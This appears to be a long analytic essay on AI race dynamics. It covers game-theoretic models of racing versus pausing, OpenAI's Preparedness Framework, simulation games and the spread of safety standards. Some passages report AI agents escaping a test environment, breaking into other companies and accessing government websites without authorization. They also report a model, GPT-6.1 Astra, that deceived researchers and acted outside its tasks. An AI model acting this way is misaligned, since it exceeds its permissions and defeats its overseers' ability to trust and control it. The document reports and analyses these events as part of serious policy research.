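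In the prisoner's dilemma, even a country that is certain its rival will hold back does better by accelerating, so assurance doesn't help unless the payoffs change. A penalty of more than 1 for accelerating would turn the first table into a trust dilemma, and a penalty of more than 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. Sharing the benefits also works, because if losing were worth 7 instead of 2, winning would add too little to justify racing.

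In the trust dilemma, both countries do best when both are careful, and they lack only confidence in each other. With the numbers in the second table, a country should be careful if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful. If the shared loss from a disaster were 8, a one-in-four chance would be enough. So the worse the disaster would be, the less rivals need to trust each other to hold back.

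### How likely must disaster be?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong reaches the same conclusion and calculates how likely disaster must be for it to hold. In the teacher's model, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does, they either win or lose control of the AI, and losing control is a disaster for everyone. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the race is a trust dilemma when the chance of disaster is above 1/(k + 1). This threshold is 50% if k is 1, 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99.

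That formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a state cannot lose if its rival has certainly stopped. Fear of losing therefore never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the amount of trust required. If k is 9, the chance of disaster is 20%, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure.

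One reader objected that k may be small for the people who decide. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure aging might value winning nearly as much as survival, and would then keep racing even if the risk were quite high.

Statements by industry leaders point to a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of them would want to keep going while the others stopped. The evidence is weak, though, because the answers committed neither company to anything, and a chief executive who meant to keep racing might well have given the same answers.

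### Threats lose force near the finish

Rivals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate by threatening to punish each other for defecting. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the two countries choose in every round whether to stay careful or accelerate, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Both stay careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

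With the payoffs in the first table and no difference in earnings along the way, this threat works if the probability of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50%, or below 10% if the shared cost is 0.2 instead of 1. At higher probabilities, a country that breaks away is too likely to win before its rival can respond.

A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice and react when its rival speeds up. If noticing takes two years instead of two months, more of the race is over before the punishment starts. The threat of punishment also weakens as AGI gets closer, when restraint would presumably matter most. Earnings before AGI favor restraint if accidents scare customers away from hasty developers, but they favor racing if customers buy the most capable model regardless.

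### When the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't

Abraham's two countries are identical. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one state can be ahead. Each chooses between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start, with 0 meaning that the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing to a safe rival is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
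- The cost of uncontrolled AI is how bad a disaster would be, compared with how good a safe win would be.
- Uncertainty determines how often the less capable state wins anyway.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses, but it carries a 15% risk of disaster, while pausing carries none. The formulas in the paper's appendix give how much harm uncontrolled AI must do for each outcome to occur. The table below assumes that the winner takes everything and that luck plays a small part. It compares equal rivals with a pair whose leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

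| Outcome | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| Trust problem: both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Equal rivals face a trust dilemma in most of the table's cases. A clear leader can pause without trusting its rival, because it will probably win anyway and racing mainly adds danger. The laggard will almost certainly lose if it pauses, so it keeps racing until it considers a disaster 3.6 times as bad as a win is good. Diplomats who want to stop a race with a clear leader should therefore worry most about what the laggard stands to lose. Reducing the winner's advantage helps both in that kind of race and between equal rivals. Equal rivals both pause without needing trust when the severity of a disaster reaches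 8.9. Cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers that threshold to 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 2.2.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that competitors who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the two-player experiment that Pham and colleagues discuss. Among its 338 participants, the link between falling behind and choosing unsafely was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The rival's last move predicted unsafe choices more consistently. After a rival chose unsafely, the odds that a player would do the same rose by more than 80%. A player's general taste for risk predicted little.

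If governments behave the same way, evidence that a rival is being careful would restrain them more than warnings about the danger. But these findings are exploratory, and the players risked only their own winnings. People might be more cautious if they risked a shared disaster.

### Where does the 15% come from?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk of racing on surveys of AI researchers. Their main source is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and the mean was between 14% and 19%. So 15% is a defensible summary of the average answer, but that answer is an estimate of the total risk from AI, while the model requires as an input the extra risk that a state takes by racing instead of pausing.

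Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey did so, and Grace and colleagues warn that expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster. They also cite an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times apart when the question was worded differently.

If the risk from racing is 5% instead of 15%, equal rivals pause together only when the cost reaches about 2.9, up from 1.6, as one would expect if racing is safer. But a state will pause even against a racing rival at a cost of 5.2, down from 8.9. This second threshold falls because the risk figure also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. A racer that takes a third of the risk gets a third of the head start, so a state that pauses alone falls less far behind. The surveys provide no evidence for that link between danger and speed.

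The model's "pause" is also less strict than a real moratorium. In the formulas, two states that pause still develop superintelligence, and one of them wins it safely. A ban that kept every state from getting superintelligence would be less attractive to a state that badly wanted it, but the model does not estimate how much less.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would move the race toward a joint pause. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing worry, but not whether any government considers a disaster two, four or nine times as bad as victory is good, and the model's outcome depends on that ratio. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized two of the cited statements.

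### Keeping pace with safety

A state or company can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study pacing, which means holding the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. Their model works as follows:

1. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for two years adds 2.
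2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g. It stands for the progress of safety research and of society's preparations.
3. While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and would end both firms' profits forever.
4. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

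Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both pace, they advance half as fast and their profits grow at 0.1. Both therefore prefer joint pacing to joint racing once the hazard reaches (1 − 0.5)(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.10, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster per year.

This compares two things that the firms would have to do together, so it cannot show what each will do by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, both countries preferred joint care, but neither chose it. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for equilibrium. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at (1 − g)(α − β), which happens to be the same 0.10. Racing stops being an equilibrium only above (1 − g)α, which is 0.25.

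| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

No rival can overtake a firm that runs at full speed, so a firm that races always gets at least what it would get if all firms raced. Below the lower cutoff of 0.10, this guaranteed minimum is more than the firm would get from pacing, so no agreement to pace will hold. Above 0.10, a firm that breaks away provokes a race that leaves it worse off.

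The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. By slowing to the safety threshold, the leader removes the danger until the rival catches up, but gives up growth of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 a year. If the hazard is greater than that, the leader is better off slowing down, even though the rival never will.

Between the cutoffs, the firms face a trust dilemma. If they discount future profits at 30% a year and the hazard is 0.15, joint pacing is worth five years of current profits to each firm, and joint racing is worth four. Both could still end up racing, because neither can bring about joint pacing alone.

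Faster safety research can lead the firms to stop racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and at a hazard of 0.15 only pacing is left, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety. Unlike most remedies, this one requires no agreement between rivals, although somebody still has to pay for the research.

Pacing also has to start early enough, because in this model AI that is already above the safety threshold stays dangerous during a pause. With a hazard of 0.15 and the same discount rate, two equal firms will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about a year. If it would take longer, both keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

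The pacing equilibrium also requires the leader to accept losing its lead, because the leader keeps to the safety threshold while the trailing firm races until it catches up. With the same numbers, a leader at the threshold accepts this only if its lead is less than about 0.9, which is 11 months of work at full speed, and races if its lead is larger.

A big lead makes the leader less willing to hold back in this model, but more willing in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Their model has a single finish line, so a state far ahead can be careful and still win. This model has no finish line, and a leader that slows down loses its advantage. An American government that expects a decisive final breakthrough might therefore think its lead over China allows it to be cautious. If it expects a long commercial and military rivalry, it might instead try to protect that lead.

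### Seeing a rival's internal models

So far, the model has assumed that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. A delay between building an AI model and deploying it makes pacing harder to sustain, and the same example shows how much harder.

After a one-year delay with g = 0.5, a firm that raced in secret is half a year's work ahead. The rival may then start racing as well, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so the lead is permanent. It raises the cheater's profits by about 16%, compared with a level race, for as long as no disaster happens. With the 30% discount rate, the longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard:

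| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

The inputs are invented, so these lengths of time are not predictions. The important result is how quickly the tolerable delay grows with the hazard. Just above the cutoff, a few months of secrecy are enough to break an agreement, while at twice the hazard the firms could tolerate years of it. Rivals that consider the danger moderate therefore need the most insight into each other's laboratories. Both firms racing is also still an equilibrium at every delay, under the looser definition that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case.

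The model probably understates the problem. It assumes that a hidden AI model is harmless until its developer deploys it, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed, as Axios reports, that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. It also assumes that a firm's top speed is fixed, but AI may raise it. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. If a better internal AI model speeds up later research, a secret lead grows during the delay and afterwards.

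A firm may therefore gain by letting others see its work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside a company to track its internal research, and name the testing organization METR as a candidate. By committing to such an arrangement, a firm gives up the option of cheating in exchange for its rival's restraint, which it values more. Whether evaluators can do this without exposing trade secrets is a separate technical question.

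Trust and visibility can substitute for each other only up to a point. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* shows that transparency can help or hurt, using an example in which each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. The hazard is so high that a racing firm would cause a disaster within a year on average. Even an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop can then be enough for a firm to stop, depending on how quickly the other firm learns of it. If the news takes three years on average, both can still stop on an agreed date. If it takes one year, each waits for the other and neither stops. If it takes six months, one firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow. But if the chance that the rival is willing falls below about 5%, no speed of detection helps.

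### From two firms to several states

Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximizing firms and say only in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China. Some of their reasoning does apply to states, which can also lose what they have in a disaster and can speed up when a rival does. A government that cares about its citizens' lives as well as its revenue should be easier to restrain than these firms, which count a disaster only as the end of their profits.

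Other differences make states harder to restrain. Companies have to release products to earn money, and each release shows rivals roughly where they stand. A military program might never release anything, so its rivals could wait indefinitely to learn where it stands. Governments may also believe that whoever wins the race will gain a decisive advantage and be able to dictate to everyone else. If they do, a rival's threat to start racing later deters them much less, as in the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues.

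States are not single decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party also competes at home, in an election every four years. The party might lose the next election over a pause that serves the country over 20 years. Such impatience also makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model if the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead of safety.

The more rivals a country has, the more it must trust each one to hold back. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if every rival holds back, and a country needs to be two-thirds sure of that, as in the second payoff table. If it is 90% sure of each rival separately, it can be 73% sure of three rivals together but only 66% sure of four, just below the two-thirds it needs. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect additional states to shrink the range in which a joint pause is stable.

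Fudenberg and Koh argue that perfect visibility would remove this difficulty. The last firm still racing would prefer to stop once all the others had. The firm before it knows this, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm. The argument works for any number of firms, but each must see every stop immediately and rely on all the others to reason the same way.

Additional players may also give the leading powers a reason to work together. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, accounts for cumulative risks, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to more countries, and finds that they could lead to cooperation on nonproliferation. Two rivals might agree to keep the technology from others even if they cannot agree to restrain themselves.

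### When rivals disagree about the danger

All the models above, except the one about suspicion over a rival's type, assume that both sides assess the danger in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their payoffs show why. Suppose Country 1 believes the shared cost is 3 and Country 2 believes it is 1. Country 2 thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates. If Country 1 knows this, it accelerates too, because being careful alone would be worse. Convincing only one government of the danger therefore doesn't stop either country from accelerating. Even if both are worried, each needs to know that the other is worried too.

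Experts cannot easily tell rivals whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of disaster reaches 10%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If those answers measured the risk of building superintelligence, researchers would split about evenly over which dilemma rivals face.

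Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among attendees at an event on the subject at Harvard, ten times the researchers' median on a similar question. The attendees had chosen to be there, so the figure mostly shows how much a government's view could depend on which advisers it chooses.

Some of the disagreement about the risk might be resolvable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. If the same is true of the officials who advise the American and Chinese governments, examining the same evidence could bring their estimates closer together. That would encourage restraint only if the less worried side became more worried. If the evidence reassured the more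 worried side instead, both governments would agree that racing was worth the risk.

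## Does competition bring dangerous capabilities sooner in practice?

Warnings about an AI race usually combine two claims. The first is that competition speeds up capabilities, so dangerous AI arrives earlier. The second is that competition weakens safety work, so AI systems are less tested and have worse safeguards when they arrive. Either could be true without the other. A company could rush to build a system and then test it for months, and a company with no rivals could still test badly because testing costs money. Formal models of the race tend to merge the claims because the developers in them usually gain speed by giving up safety.

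Events in 2025 and 2026 give some support to both claims. During that time, a leading company also paused its own training and held back a model it had planned to release.

### Faster releases, or faster research?

New models come out quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Pressure from rivals could explain this pace, but so could technical progress. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for the most dangerous capabilities, advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Better models are therefore ready more often, and a company without rivals might also have released more of them.

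Release dates are a poor measure of when capabilities arrive. A rival's launch might lead a company to release a model a month early without changing when the company built it. To show that competition brings capabilities sooner, researchers would need evidence that it leads companies to start large training runs earlier or to spend more on them.

If competition brings dangerous capabilities sooner, it most likely does so by attracting investment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that better AI attracts more investment in AI companies and specialized hardware. Investors who expect the leader to take most of the profits have a reason to invest early. But competitors also waste effort by repeating each other's experiments and hiding their results, and governments deny each other chips. Competition probably speeds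 up research on balance, because it draws in money that a lone developer would have less reason to spend, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### A clause about less careful rivals

The evidence on safety work is more direct, because OpenAI has written down how a rival's conduct could change its own. Its framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

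A section called "Marginal risk" deals with a rival that releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
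- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it that month. The third condition is meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety", and it would partly succeed. If two developers have the same clause and equally good safeguards, neither can use the other as a reason to cut back. If one did cut back, the other would still have to keep its safeguards stronger. But if a developer without such a rule releases a dangerous system with hardly any protection, the others may weaken their safeguards to just above that level.

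The first condition is also weaker than it looks, because the more reckless a rival is, the more easily OpenAI can meet it. Once anyone can get help with a biological weapon from an unprotected model, a second such model adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for misuse, since an attacker will choose the product with the weakest safeguards, and stricter rules elsewhere would mostly inconvenience honest users. It works less well for loss of control, because each badly guarded model adds its own chance of an accident. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%.

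Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, it must consider, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that competitors' models already pose. The framework does not attach the three conditions to this step. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore change the outcome of an ordinary release decision without any public acknowledgment.

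In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and in August it announced that it would revise the framework. The clause shows that OpenAI foresaw that competition could lead it to lower its standards and gave itself permission in advance, but not that it has ever used that permission.

### Are safety reviews getting shorter?

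According to The Decoder, OpenAI published the revised framework soon after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The framework puts automated tests first because they can keep up with frequent releases. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts.

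A shorter review can be as good as a longer one if software does in an hour what took testers a week. But automated tests measure only stand-ins for a dangerous capability, and the deep dives are partly meant to check whether those stand-ins are reliable. To tell whether reviews have got worse, we would need to know how many problems the longer reviews caught that the shorter ones would have missed.

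The evidence about staff is similarly uncertain. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Even if the Financial Times is right, the closure would not show that a rival caused it, because companies reorganize for many reasons.

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other company policies would deal with it. The framework gives no evidence that OpenAI wanted fewer obstacles to a release, though a critic might suspect it. So there is some evidence that safety work has shrunk in places, but much less that competition is the reason.

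### OpenAI slows itself down

OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

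Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what this had involved. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. A new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

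OpenAI accepted these disadvantages while its competitors were free to carry on, but the slowdown was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model that month.

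The framework also had a stricter rule that required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI let some of the work on Astra continue under its new security requirements and kept a large part of the rest paused. That complied with the rule only if the new requirements met a Critical standard, which OpenAI decided for itself.

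The second slowdown came in late September. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. The following week it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Jain said it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. NPR calls the decision a delay, while Gangwar calls it a cancellation.

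The decision is evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. Gangwar reports that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, which is what customers pay for. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and the company acted on them.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is weaker evidence that competition does no harm. A model that deceives its users and opens applications without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons not to release it. The decision would be stronger evidence if the model had worked perfectly for customers and endangered only other people. A company that releases a new model every few weeks also loses less by dropping one. OpenAI was also under outside pressure, since it announced the decision a day before AI executives were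 due to meet President Trump. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then joined other industry leaders in calling for a general slowdown.

The two pauses show that a company partly chooses its own pace, but they do not show how fast OpenAI would have moved without rivals.

### Is there a race with China?

Competition between states may matter more than competition between companies, because governments decide whether to regulate. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Rendall and colleagues count the administration among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. The program would have been a clear case of rivalry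 speeding up AI if the government had carried it out.

However, a government that already dislikes regulation may cite China even when China is not its real reason for opposing safety rules. One check is whether it also opposes safety rules for technologies in which China is no threat. If it does, fear of China probably explains less of its opposition than the government claims.

Some scholars doubt that the United States and China are racing at all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who run simulations of AI competition, cite a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh when they write that powerful actors are tempted to see AI as a race and to neglect the dangers they share. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He wrote that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated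 actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

A common version of this argument is that China's government cares more about spreading the use of AI than about reaching superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to win. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. For example, it allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

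It also matters who gains from describing AI as a race against foreign rivals. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. The US Air Force's mistaken belief in a Soviet lead in missiles shows how expensive such an exaggeration can be. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg may well believe this, but Meta would also profit from such actions.

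The argument that there is no race has weak points. Public behavior is poor evidence about a military program, which a government would hide. Loosening export limits may only show that chip sales are profitable, and Washington tightened its limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting in November. Chinese attitudes may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues list among their sources an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

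Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, American companies would still be competing with each other. The clause in OpenAI's framework applies to any other developer, wherever it is based. The argument does undermine the claim that the United States must forgo safety rules because China is racing to superintelligence.

The idea of an AI race could also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the idea takes hold. In a trust dilemma, a false belief about the rival is enough to start a race. If American officials think China is racing, they speed up. Chinese officials see this and speed up too, and American officials take that as proof they were right. By then it would be very hard to tell whether the race began with a mistake or was coming anyway.

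### Forty-three simulated races

Role-playing games let researchers watch the whole sequence from competition to dangerous capabilities, though the players aren't real national leaders. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and five conference sessions had 20 to 60.

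Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn stands for two years. In a turn, each team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its AI research effort without knowing the others' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

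Several patterns kept coming back:

- Companies nearly always raced each other when all research was public.
- Companies spent a good deal of time convincing governments that safety was important, but put most of their own research into capabilities and turned to safety in a hurry at the end.
- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn. Each then had to roll for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the outcome.
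- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players sometimes paused before they reached artificial general intelligence, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

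The games therefore fit both claims about competition. Players with public research still raced, whereas Gan found that labs stop racing if they immediately publish everything they discover. The players may have raced because a team could still gain by being first to use what everyone knew, or because it could hire more researchers and reach the next discovery sooner.

The games cannot show how likely any of this is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game to resemble a race and gave the teams conditions for winning, so the players could hardly have discovered that there was no race. They also ran no version without competition for comparison. The refusal to delay at the end may also come partly from the rules, since a team that waited on the last turn had no later turn in which to deploy. A real company can wait and deploy later, and OpenAI did wait when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.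 But that was one model in a long series, and no company has yet faced the players' choice between deploying a transformative system and letting a rival do so first.

The findings also depend on the people involved. Three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions, interpreted the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so much of the evidence comes from memory. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America. At least 39 sessions included someone working in or training for AI development or governance. Players usually portrayed China as consistent and at least as careful about safety as the United States, but many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Their portrayal is better evidence of how Western specialists imagine China than of what China would do.

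The games do show that good intentions are not enough to stop a race. Many of these players already worried about AI risk, and all five conference sessions took place within the effective altruism community, which takes that risk very seriously. The players still raced once they had a rival and a way to win. The facilitators had also set a faster pace of AI progress than they thought likely, to surprise the players, and by 2024 they found that this pace had been more accurate than their own expectations.

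### What could stand in for a world without competition?

Any estimate of how much later dangerous capabilities would have come without competition is a guess, because competition among several companies and at least two major powers has shaped the only history of AI there is. Some indirect evidence could still narrow the guess.

Companies could publish the dates when they started and finished testing each model. If testing regularly got shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch, that would support the claim that competition weakens safety work. Researchers would have to allow for discoveries that reach every company at about the same time, because these could lead to a cluster of hurried releases without any company reacting to another.

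Internal records would be even better evidence, since they might contain the reasons for decisions. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary. A regulator or court with access to those documents could see how often the group discussed a rival's launch when deciding whether to ask for more tests.

Another test is how OpenAI's rivals respond to its pauses. If they slowed their own training once they learned of a pause, that would suggest they had been racing mainly out of fear of being left behind. If they went on as before or sped up, they probably wanted the lead for its own sake. The August pause is a poor example because the public learned of it only after the two weeks were over, and because it followed a security incident that might have made any company more cautious. A pause of fixed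 length, announced in advance, would be more informative.

Game designers could also randomly assign some groups of players to a version with a single developer and others to a version with several, which is impossible with historical cases. Any difference between the groups would still be evidence about players, not governments, but it would separate the effects of competition from what people do with a powerful technology when they have no rivals.

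## Are safety standards adopted when countries do not cooperate?

Safety standards can spread between countries that have no agreement to adopt them. By March 2025, twelve companies from the United States, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had published plans for managing severe AI risks, although no law yet required them to. But getting a company to write a safety plan is much easier than getting it to delay a model. And none of the ways standards spread works well on a developer that cares little about foreign customers or its reputation.

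### How a standard spreads without a treaty

A large market can set terms for everyone who sells there. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls the EU's 2016 privacy law the clearest example. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted its terms to keep access to European customers, and the law has influenced company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries.

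Whether a company applies one market's rule everywhere depends on how much a separate version for that market would cost. Suppose a developer earns 25% of its profit in Europe, and following a European rule in all its models would cost 10% of its total profit. If a separate European model would cost 15%, the company follows the rule worldwide. If it would cost only 2%, as it might when the rule merely requires a label on finished images, the company adds the labels only in Europe. If every way of complying costs more than 25%, the company leaves Europe. Rules about training are therefore more likely than rules about labels to be applied outside Europe, because few developers want to pay for training twice.

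Buyers can demand a standard too. Trager and colleagues mention that wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council can sell for more because customers trust that foresters harvested it sustainably. A hospital that buys an AI model can't see how the developer tested it, so a certificate might be worth paying for. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns of two common failures. A company may display the certificate without following the practices it certifies, or it may meet every requirement and the program may still not achieve its goal.

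Insurers have a stronger reason than buyers to check safety, because they pay for accidents. London's marine insurers were grading ships' hulls in the 1760s. AI insurers could press developers to prevent frequent, moderate losses, such as leaks of customer data. They would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because a policy limits what the insurer pays and a bankrupt company can't pay for the rest of the damage.

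Companies also copy each other. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a few developers began to publish safety plans in September 2023, and others followed. Their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, helps them do it. Its *Publications* page lists briefs on the components of a safety plan (November 2024), risk thresholds (February 2025) and incident reporting (May 2026). Public templates make copying easy, but escape clauses can spread the same way, such as the one that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker.

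Legislators also copy standards, sometimes down to the exact number. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) records that President Biden's executive order on AI required reports from developers who used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A California bill then used the same threshold. The governor vetoed that bill and Trump revoked the order, but California used the threshold again in the law it passed in 2025.

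### What stops it

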